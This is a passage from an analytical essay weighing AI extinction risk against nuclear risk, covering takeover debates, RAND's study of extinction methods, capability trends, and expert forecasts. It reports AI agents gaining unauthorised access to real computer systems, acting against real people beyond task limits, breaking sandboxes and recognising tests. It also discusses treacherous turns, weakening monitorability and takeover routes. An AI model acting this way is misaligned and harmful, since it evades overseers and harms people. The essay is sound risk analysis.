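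Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment under Soares's post. He agreed that a wholly indifferent system might kill everyone, but thought complete indifference was unlikely. He guessed that killing people would gain a system only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, so even a very slight preference for keeping people alive would be enough to spare them. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people would spend far more than that on preserving the environment, or on not killing strangers they mostly don't care about. He knew of no plausible account of AI psychology that could make anyone confident that a system would not care at all.

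Soares replied that he thought an AI was moderately likely to care slightly about something a bit like human beings. He worried that the AI would then make something it liked better. People who want to protect nature might still change it, for instance to stop wild animals from suffering. He thinks that getting an AI to care about actual people, and to keep caring as it becomes more capable, is nearly as hard as solving alignment as a whole.

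Christiano has the stronger argument on one point. Arnault ignores a stranger's request for $77 because it is one of billions of things he could spend the money on. People would not be just one of billions of things to an AI that they had created and that had learned from their writing. But that would not necessarily make them safe, and Soares is right that an AI's slight interest in people could take forms that nobody would want.

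Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50 percent. He thought the most likely cause was war between AI systems, because a system fighting an equal might need every advantage, including whatever resources people were using. Rapid industrial growth might also ruin the climate. A fairly weak AI might kill people because it had no safer way to win, whereas a very strong one could easily let them live. This creates a tension in the extinction argument, because the systems most able to overpower humanity would have the least need to kill anyone to do it.

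Ryan Greenblatt worked through the probabilities in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month and cost less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. He gives an 85 percent chance that it would have at least some slight motive to do so, and a 20 percent chance that a slight motive would not be enough, because the system was in a hurry, say, or in a race with other AI systems. Together these give

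0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.7

or about a 70 percent chance that a slight motive exists and is enough. After allowing for stronger motives and other ways people might die, he gets these estimates:

| Cause, if a misaligned AI takes over | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Side effects of industrial expansion | 15% |
| The takeover itself | 5% |
| An active wish to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 4% |
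| Total, rounded | about 25% |

He expects about 35 percent of people to die in the cases where humanity survives. The expected death toll is then

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.5

or about half of everyone alive. Greenblatt calls these "pretty low-effort notes", and the figures are guesses. He also counts people as survivors if they agree to have their minds copied into computers, so the chance that no biological human beings would remain is presumably higher. One commenter, who put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent, would reach a far grimmer total.

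Carl Shulman, another researcher, largely agreed with Christiano and objected to how Soares and Yudkowsky talk about the subject. They care most about who will control the resources of the wider universe, which depends little on whether an AI keeps a few billion people alive on one planet. Most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed. Shulman wrote that if people will probably survive, it is deceptive to say they will almost certainly be killed. Soares denied misleading anyone and said his post was only about what an indifferent system would do.

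An AI would need few resources to spare people, which is a good reason to doubt that a takeover would be certain to kill everyone. But the chance of extinction from a takeover would still be far higher than the evidence supports for a nuclear war. If Greenblatt is roughly right, one AI takeover in four would leave nobody alive, while even one in a thousand looks like a high estimate for nuclear wars.

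### Misuse, and what success could bring

A dictator using AI to design a plague would pose a different danger from AI takeover, which Greenblatt defines to exclude AI systems that a group of people controls. Solving alignment would not prevent such misuse, because an obedient system could do exactly what the dictator asked, and the system might not need to be close to superintelligent. But hardly anyone wants to kill all of humanity, so a user with ordinary ambitions would have good reason to stop well before that. A misaligned AI might have no such reason.

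AI also differs from nuclear weapons in its potential benefits. In Oxford, Yudkowsky called it a "global catastrophic opportunity", because a friendly superintelligence could help with almost every other risk. In his chapter he argued that people should therefore hope to develop friendly AI before molecular manufacturing. A friendly AI could help defend against self-replicators, whereas better nanotechnology would make AI easier to build but no easier to build safely.

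Nuclear weapons have far fewer potential benefits than AI. They may deter some wars, and in 2002 Bostrom mentioned that a rocket carrying a nuclear bomb could divert an asteroid, but they can't find a vaccine or design a safer reactor, as AI could.

The possible benefits of AI are a reason not to delay it forever, but they don't justify hurrying. Suppose that all other extinction risks together were 1 in 1,000 a year, an invented figure that is probably too high. Waiting 20 years for a superintelligence that could remove them would then add about 2 percentage points of extinction risk. If the extra time reduced the risk from AI by more than that, waiting would lower the total risk of extinction. This calculation leaves out people who would die in the meantime of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured.

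In 2008 Yudkowsky thought someone was bound to build advanced AI, because computers are everywhere and nobody can control them the way governments control uranium. He told the conference that regulation offered no easy solution and recommended mathematical research on friendly AI. Bill Joy had proposed that humanity agree never to build advanced AI. By 2024 Yudkowsky had moved much closer to Joy's position and wanted an international treaty to shut down superintelligence development worldwide.

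## Could an AI system carry out an extinction, and what do present systems show?

People who expect a superintelligence to kill everyone usually say little about how, partly because they think a far cleverer opponent would use methods nobody can foresee. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation considered foreseeable methods, asking whether an AI system could kill all of humanity with nuclear weapons, with engineered diseases, or by deliberately overheating the planet.

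AI researchers had been warning of extinction for some time. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports that in May 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Vermeer, a physical scientist, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that those two threats seemed much more tangible to him. His team therefore started from the sceptical hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively an extinction threat", which a single convincing scenario would disprove. People seemed too numerous, adaptable and widely spread for AI to kill them all.

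The team asked whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, but did not assess whether it would try. They did not count a collapse of civilisation with survivors as extinction.

### Nuclear weapons, disease and heat

Nuclear weapons looked the least able to cause extinction. The researchers considered an AI system that a government had given a role in launch decisions, one that deceived leaders into firing, and one that took control of the weapons without permission. They found no plausible way for any of these to end in extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads and aimed them to raise as much soot as possible, Vermeer expects less soot than the dinosaur-killing asteroid produced. That scenario goes a little further than most studies of nuclear winter, which assume the targets are chosen to win a war.

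The researchers could not settle the case of disease. If a pandemic infects a share a of N people and kills a share d of those it infects, then

survivors = N × (1 − a × d)

A disease that infected all 8.3 billion people and killed 99.99 percent of them would leave 830,000 alive. If it also missed one person in a thousand, more than nine million would survive, and making it deadlier would hardly change that. Vermeer and his colleagues thought engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone they infected. But some communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening, and an AI would have to reach them or kill them in another way. The team could neither tell whether this was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

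Overheating the planet came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The team thought people could survive ordinary climate change, if necessary by moving to the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a quantity of these gases smaller than the world's yearly output of plastic could leave nowhere habitable. The RAND report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The researchers were unsure what AI would add, though. Any human or machine that tried this would have to run an enormous chemical industry without international monitors noticing or anyone stopping it.

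An AI could also combine methods. The team points out that a disease would not need to kill over 99 percent of people if a second weapon killed many of the survivors. A much smaller human population would also be more vulnerable to natural disasters.

### Four requirements

In the RAND team's analysis, an AI would need four things to cause extinction by these means: extinction as its objective, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running without people to maintain it. Vermeer writes that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. He concludes that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about and could not happen by accident, but that it is "not absurd" to say AI could do it. He also thinks someone could plausibly build a system that met all four requirements, perhaps unintentionally.

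AI systems like today's depend on people for maintenance, which is a good reason not to expect them to cause extinction. Their data centres need electricity, repairs and spare parts. A system that killed the people who provide these would soon stop working, probably while many others were still alive. That protection would disappear if robots could do the same jobs.

It is less clear that an AI would have to aim for extinction to cause it. Greenblatt attributes most of the extinction risk from an AI takeover to side effects of industrial expansion, and much less to any wish to kill people. RAND's three methods seem to require intent. For example, its researchers say nobody could overheat the planet enough to cause extinction by accident, because they would have to hide the work from other people. But an AI that already ran the world's industry would not need to hide the work, and heat from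 its factories might overheat the planet even if the AI didn't intend it.

The RAND team's conclusion also depends on how it framed the question. The team could keep its hypothesis as long as no scenario was conclusive, whereas Bostrom in 2002 was willing to call something an existential risk if people could not yet rule it out. Based on RAND's findings, disease and overheating would both meet Bostrom's standard.

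Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development, because people care a great deal about its likely benefits. He recommends cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the strongest heat-trapping chemicals, watching more closely for new diseases, and funding AI safety research. The first three would be sensible even if AI never became dangerous. His case against a shutdown is a judgement about what people should risk for those benefits, and the study of weapons has little bearing on it.

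### An AI that already had control

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to inform the public about these risks, replied a month later with *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would keep to three methods that people had already thought of. Its main complaint was that RAND had skipped a step. People who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone they want to rule. In 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and a country of nine million surrendered:

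1,150 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 0.013%

An AI might need to kill only a similarly small share of humanity, or nobody, if it could manipulate people through the media or pay them to do what it wanted. The Observatory argues that once in control, it could cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

An AI with unlimited time would not need a weapon able to reach everyone. If it kept births so low that each generation was half the size of the one before, the population would fall from 8.3 billion to fewer than 1,000 in 23 generations, or about 700 years.

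The Rotterdam comparison is less convincing. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already overrun much of their country, and most could expect to survive the occupation. People who thought an AI meant to kill them all would have much less reason to surrender. On the other hand, humanity would have no outside allies like those who eventually freed the Netherlands.

One commenter on the post defended RAND's narrower question. He argued that an AI in control would still have a limited set of tools, and that nuclear weapons would be no more lethal if an AI used them, so critics should describe a method that works. The reply was that whoever controls a population can order some people to kill others, as many historical genocides show, and that an AI would have billions of years to finish.

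RAND's researchers assume that people remain free to notice an attack, hide from it and fight back, so an AI has to overcome resistance at every stage. The Observatory assumes that an AI could take over the world permanently. If that is possible, RAND's calculations matter much less, and human survival depends mainly on the AI's goals, which Soares and Christiano disagree about. But the Observatory describes the takeover only loosely and admits that its account is speculative. RAND's study is the better guide to an AI that tried to kill everyone quickly, before it had secure control of anything.

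### How much can present systems do?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded in February that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently. It added that the systems were improving at some of those abilities, such as working without supervision, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control was.

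AI systems have improved quickly since then. METR, an American nonprofit that tests them, measures their progress by "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person would take. In March 2025 the best time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If H₀ is the time horizon today, then after t months it would be

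H = H₀ × 2^(t ÷ 3.6)

which is a tenfold increase every year. Another year of the same growth would turn 27 hours into about 270, or nearly seven working weeks.

The growth rate is more certain than the number of hours. METR had to estimate most of the human times in its new set of tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but the time horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error that large, the 27-hour figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Equal multiples of the time horizon may also represent very different amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes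 to five hours.

These tasks are also a poor model of an attempt to overpower humanity. Most of them involve software, a computer can check the answers, and a model that fails can be run again. A secret plan might have only one chance, and every step would have to work.

Models do worse on tasks whose answers are hard to check. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving on such tasks too. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that METR rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, a year after rating every model clearly below it.

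Ramez Naam, an author and investor, compared METR's chart with figures from inside AI companies in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He found time horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google for real research work at 80 percent reliability. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. If he is right, the chart is much better evidence that AI is improving than that AI can run a long project alone.

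Even so, AI already seems to be speeding up AI research, as I. J. Good predicted. METR studied this at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, in October 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about 1.9 times the historical pace, though anything from 1.3 to 3 would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the extra speed, which gives

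1 + 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 1.7

or progress about 1.7 times as fast because of AI. Outsiders cannot check this properly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster.

The estimate persuaded some forecasters that very capable systems are close. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expect AI systems to become so good at research in 2027 that a company would rather keep them than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. A 1.7-fold increase in speed makes the first premise of the extinction argument, that people can build systems far more capable than themselves, harder to dismiss than it was in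 2008. It does not establish that an intelligence explosion has begun, because Thorstad may still be right that improvements get harder to find.

### Novices and experts in the laboratory

The disease scenario depends on skilled work with living things, which people may not be able to learn from a chatbot. Hong and co-authors tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to use AI models or to rely on the internet without them while attempting a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. About 5 percent of those with AI and 7 percent of those without it completed the set, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance.

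This trial is better evidence than a written test of biology because it measures what people can actually do. But so few people in either group succeeded that it could have missed a moderate benefit, and the AI models it tested are now more than a year old. It also tested whether AI helps beginners, which is relevant to misuse but less relevant to an AI acting for itself, since that AI might hire experts or use robots.

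Anthropic now treats its best models as able to help people with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the company's higher threshold for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, the successor to Mythos 5.1, had not crossed that higher threshold.

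Anthropic based this partly on an exercise in which specialists used the model on difficult research problems. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the specialists' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports produced with Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants whose views Anthropic reported, 27 said they could not have done the task in the allotted 16 hours without the model. But no report scored more than three out of ten for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, though it was often wrong about which ideas were new or important. Anthropic called these errors "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". METR found a similar weakness in the tests that models designed.

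Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed with Anthropic's decision but doubted that this kind of exercise would reveal a sudden leap in ability in time. Even a model above the higher threshold would be far from able to carry out RAND's disease scenario, which also requires reaching every isolated community.

### Good behaviour under test

Evidence about what AI systems would try to do is harder to interpret than evidence about what they can do. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 as "low". It called the risk from its models "very low" until August 2026, when it raised the rating after several models behaved badly in cybersecurity tests.

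In four of these incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. An outside partner had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but had connected them to the real internet by mistake, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, AI agents took sustained action against real people beyond the limits of their task, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026). AISI paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened security.

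The incidents support the worry that a system pursuing a task can do harm its operators never intended, and that the operators may take weeks or months to find out. Anthropic identified the fourth case, from January 2026, only in August. The incidents are not good evidence for the stronger claim that the models wanted power or survival. The Claude models had been told that the targets were not real, and breaking into computers was the kind of task they had been given in the tests.

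Newer models look better by some measures. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports on tests in which Anthropic weakened the barriers around its models. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside those barriers in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5. Its training may have made it more likely to stay within limits, or it may have recognised more often that it was being tested.

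AI models now very often recognize that they are being tested. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. But if it behaves well only when it thinks someone is checking, its good test results are much weaker evidence of how it will behave at other times.

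Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model misbehaved every time it did not suspect a test, and suspected one 96 percent of the time. The chance that it would behave well throughout n independent tests is

P(no misbehaviour) = 0.96ⁿ

which is about 2 percent for 100 tests, so testers would almost certainly catch it. They would have a much harder time with a model that misbehaved rarely, or that suspected a test without showing it.

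Anthropic also looks for test awareness inside the model. In 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, signs of that awareness appeared to influence a choice the model made, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. The pseudonymous writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company does not say how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Readers would need that information most to decide how far to trust the other results.

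Monitoring models while they work is an alternative to testing them in advance, but in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. They also write that "alignment is not solved".

Anthropic's rating of "low" depends on a long argument with several uncertain steps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, among other things, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the company would very likely have noticed severe misalignment throughout a model, and that it could probably limit the harm from narrower misalignment. The report acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes and that dangerous abilities could appear suddenly in larger models. METR reviewed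 the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but the reviewers had access only to the company's internal report and called their work relatively lightweight.

The rating may well be right for present models, which are probably too weak to overpower humanity whatever their goals. But it provides little reassurance about a system strong enough to do so, because the argument for it depends partly on that weakness.

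### Would people give an AI that much power?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the extinction argument overstates the importance of intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign their buildings and change how people worked. They distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change the world. Even a very intelligent system needs someone to give it control of a power grid or a laboratory, and people are slow to trust new technology with dangerous work.

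Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to the hypothetical AI that destroys the world to make paperclips. They argue that a system that took its instructions so literally would make damaging mistakes in minor jobs, and its owners would never give it an important one. They would keep AI safe with the methods ordinarily used for complicated systems, such as audits, limited permissions and automatic shut-offs, and do not claim that developers can give it perfect goals. They regard deception as an engineering problem like any other.

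Some recent evidence supports them. Naam's figures suggest that AI is much less useful in real work than its test results imply. Kapoor told reporters in November 2026 that he was not surprised to see models struggle with METR's open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. To meet RAND's requirements, an AI would also need physical control, and people would have several chances to refuse it that control.

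The obvious reply to the argument about promotion is Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a capable system might do every minor job well because that was the best way to get an important one. Its owners would see a perfect record. In 2014 this was only a thought experiment. Nobody has found a present model doing it, but some models can usually tell when they are being tested, which is at least one of the abilities it requires.

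People also sometimes grant AI systems power by accident. The Claude models reached real computer systems because somebody set up a test wrongly. One can reply that such mistakes happen with every new technology and that the companies found and fixed them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety to improve this way, but it can do so only as long as the mistakes are small enough to survive.

The comparison with electricity is weakest inside AI companies. A hospital may take ten years to trust an AI system, but an AI company can use a new model in its own research the same day, because it has no customers to persuade and few rules to satisfy. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is roughly right, this is already happening. Research could then speed up long before the rest of the economy adapts. However, an AI that excelled at research would still need factories, robots or human helpers to threaten anyone's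 life.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed the disagreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written with Lifland and two other forecasters. Both sides agree that AI will remain a normal technology until someone builds a system that can do nearly everything people can, and that such a system would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. Lifland now expects AI to overtake the best human researchers in 2027, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to take decades, so evidence from the next few years should favour one side.

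## How likely do experts and forecasters think each extinction is?

Participants in an informal survey at the 2008 Oxford conference thought nuclear war was twice as likely as AI to kill a billion people by 2100, but only a fifth as likely to kill everyone. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports their median answers. The last column below divides the median for extinction by the median for a billion deaths.

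| Cause, before 2100 | A million deaths | A billion deaths | Extinction | Extinction ÷ a billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 3% |
| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |

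Extinction would involve far more than a billion deaths, so for any one person's answers

P(extinction, given a billion deaths) = P(extinction) ÷ P(a billion deaths)

This ratio is a better explanation than overall likelihood for how the Oxford speakers sorted the threats. Participants gave nuclear war and nanotechnology weapons the same 10 percent chance of killing a billion people. They rated nanotechnology weapons five times as likely to cause extinction only because they thought fewer people would survive such a disaster.

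The ratios are only a rough guide, because dividing one group median by another can give a different result from taking the median of each person's own ratio. Suppose three people give a billion deaths a chance of 2, 10 and 20 percent, and extinction a chance of 2, 0.1 and 1 percent. The median for extinction is 1 percent and the median for a billion deaths is 10 percent, so the ratio of the medians is 10 percent. But the three people's own ratios are 100, 1 and 5 percent, with a median of 5 percent. The 100 percent for AI therefore doesn't mean that everyone surveyed in Oxford thought an AI that killed a billion people would certainly kill everyone else.

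The 10 percent estimate for nuclear war is much higher than the physical evidence supports. It also fits poorly with Bailey's report that the nuclear specialists did not consider nuclear war an extinction threat. Some participants recommended cutting the number of weapons below "the threshold for existential catastrophe", which suggests they thought the arsenals of 2008 were above it.

The participants' median estimate of the chance of extinction from all causes was 19 percent, but Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results cautiously. They left out blank answers, which would make the medians too high if some participants left a blank to mean zero. They also warned that people tend to give a higher total when a danger is split into its separate causes (unpacking bias) and to overrate dangers that come easily to mind (the availability heuristic). The participants were at a conference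 about catastrophes, so many dangers would have come to mind easily.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much more careful exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, between June and October 2022. It involved 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. Participants made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, wrote down their reasons, tried to change one another's minds, and revised their forecasts. The institute offered money for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations.

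It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. This definition of extinction is slightly looser than the ordinary one, since a group of that size might recover.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, according to AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
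| AI, according to superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons, according to nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Nuclear weapons, according to superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |

As in 2008, superforecasters thought nuclear weapons more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, by a factor of almost two, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. This is better evidence than the Oxford survey, because the superforecasters spent months on the questions and few of them worked professionally on extinction risk. The expert figures for nuclear weapons are weaker evidence because they come from only 13 people.

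The nuclear experts' and superforecasters' estimates differed by a factor of two for catastrophe and seven for extinction. The institute suggests that the two groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of a nuclear conflict. Some participants thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that even a global war would.

They also had trouble finding a starting point. Most said that nuclear catastrophes had happened zero times, because the bombs of 1945 killed far less than 10 percent of humanity. Others counted any hostile use of nuclear weapons, which made one or two events in 77 years. Some of those who started from zero used the "rule of three", by which the yearly chance of something that has not happened in n years is probably below 3 ÷ n:

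3 ÷ 77 ≈ 3.9% a year

A yearly chance of 3.9 percent would add up to about 95 percent over the 78 years to 2100. The record therefore rules out almost nothing, and the forecasters had to rely on judgement. One team wrote that the choice of starting point could change the answer tenfold or more.

Concern about nuclear terrorism had faded since 2005, when most experts in Senator Lugar's survey thought terrorists were more likely than governments to use a nuclear weapon. Superforecasters later gave a non-state group a 0.02 percent chance of being the first to use one against a nuclear power or its ally by 2030, compared with 1 percent for Russia. Some forecasters ruled out a catastrophe caused by terrorists.

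Experts and superforecasters differed on AI risk partly because they disagreed about how soon very capable systems would arrive. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour, or had changed the world about as much. According to the institute and Rose Hadshar, the superforecasters who answered raised their median for human extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 percent. The experts' figure was still six times as high, so the two groups also disagreed about what such systems would do.

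### Ord's figures

Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) are probably the most widely quoted. He gives misaligned AI a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, in the wide sense, by 2120, engineered pandemics 1 in 30, and nuclear war 1 in 1,000.

| | AI | Nuclear war or weapons | AI ÷ nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford participants, 2008 | 5% | 1% | 5 |
| Ord, 2020 (wide sense) | 10% | 0.1% | 100 |
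| Experts, 2022 | 3% | 0.55% | 5.5 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 5.1 |

In three of the four rows, the risk from AI is roughly five times the risk from nuclear weapons, although the figures differ more than tenfold across those rows. The similar ratios may be partly luck, because the AI experts and nuclear experts were different people. Ord's hundredfold gap comes mostly from his high figure for AI. His nuclear figure lies between those of the superforecasters and the nuclear experts, even though he counts more outcomes than they did.

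None of the nuclear figures is settled. The institute lists earlier estimates from 0.005 percent to 1.58 percent, a 300-fold range. The estimates use different definitions and dates, but those differences are far too small to explain the spread.

### Asking AI researchers

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published AI research in leading venues. One version of their question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for the 1,321 answers, with the middle 90 percent running from 0 to 70 percent. Depending on the wording, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome that bad,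 according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

The 5 percent covers both extinction and a future in which people live on without any power over what happens to them, though newspapers often report it as the chance of extinction alone. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is fairly likely but extinction is unlikely could answer 20 percent. The question is therefore closer to Ord's than to the tournament's.

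This survey and the tournament are both out of date on AI, and an older survey is even more so. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The experts expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI in less than 30 years.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the newest large panel of experts. In May and June 2026, it asked them about catastrophes that kill more than 10 percent of humanity, but the panel has not given a figure for extinction. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

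| Chance that AI causes a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15 percent by 2100, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, the share attributed to AI was about 30 percent. If a quarter of AI catastrophes ended in extinction, a proportion based on the AI experts' medians in 2022, the risk of extinction by 2100 would be about 0.5 percent in the slow scenario and 2.5 percent in the rapid one. These figures are rough because they combine estimates from two different groups. Some of the panel doubted that a catastrophe would ever kill 10 percent of humanity, because they expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act first.

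Another recent study gives numbers that sound far more alarming. Noetel (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reports that 272 experts judged each of 24 risks from AI more than 5 percent likely to have catastrophic outcomes. If the 24 risks were independent and each had a chance of exactly 5 percent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71%

The risks overlap a good deal, so the true total would be lower. Sandberg and Bostrom's unpacking bias is a particular concern here because the experts considered a long list of dangers one at a time. "Catastrophic" also includes many outcomes short of extinction.

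### Who answers, and what the question says

Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard University, the organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of the 2023 question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 percent, three times the researchers' mean. People who attend an event on AI and extinction are more worried than most, and AI had also advanced since 2023. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes a 2025 survey in which three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. Epoch AI characterises the respondents roughly as junior AI professionals with views common among people who work on AI safety.

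The tournament had the same problem to a lesser degree. About 42 percent of its experts, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats extinction risk as one of its main causes. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51 percent of the experts had dropped out, against 19 percent of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. The reader was guessing about their personalities, but such a high dropout rate makes it hard to say whom the remaining experts represent.

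Individual researchers' statements are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from this autumn. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 percent and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Hubinger and Williams may disagree less than they appear to, because Hubinger may expect some regulation. These researchers are well informed and their alarm deserves attention, but averaging their figures would make no sense because they cover different periods and conditions.

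Small changes in wording can affect estimates more than expertise does. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when it asked for percentages. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may write 1 percent when asked for a percentage and 1 in 10 million when asked for odds. An employee of the institute expected a weaker effect among the tournament's participants, because the experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters work with probabilities all the time. That seems right, but even an effect a thousand times weaker would be larger than the gap between experts and superforecasters.

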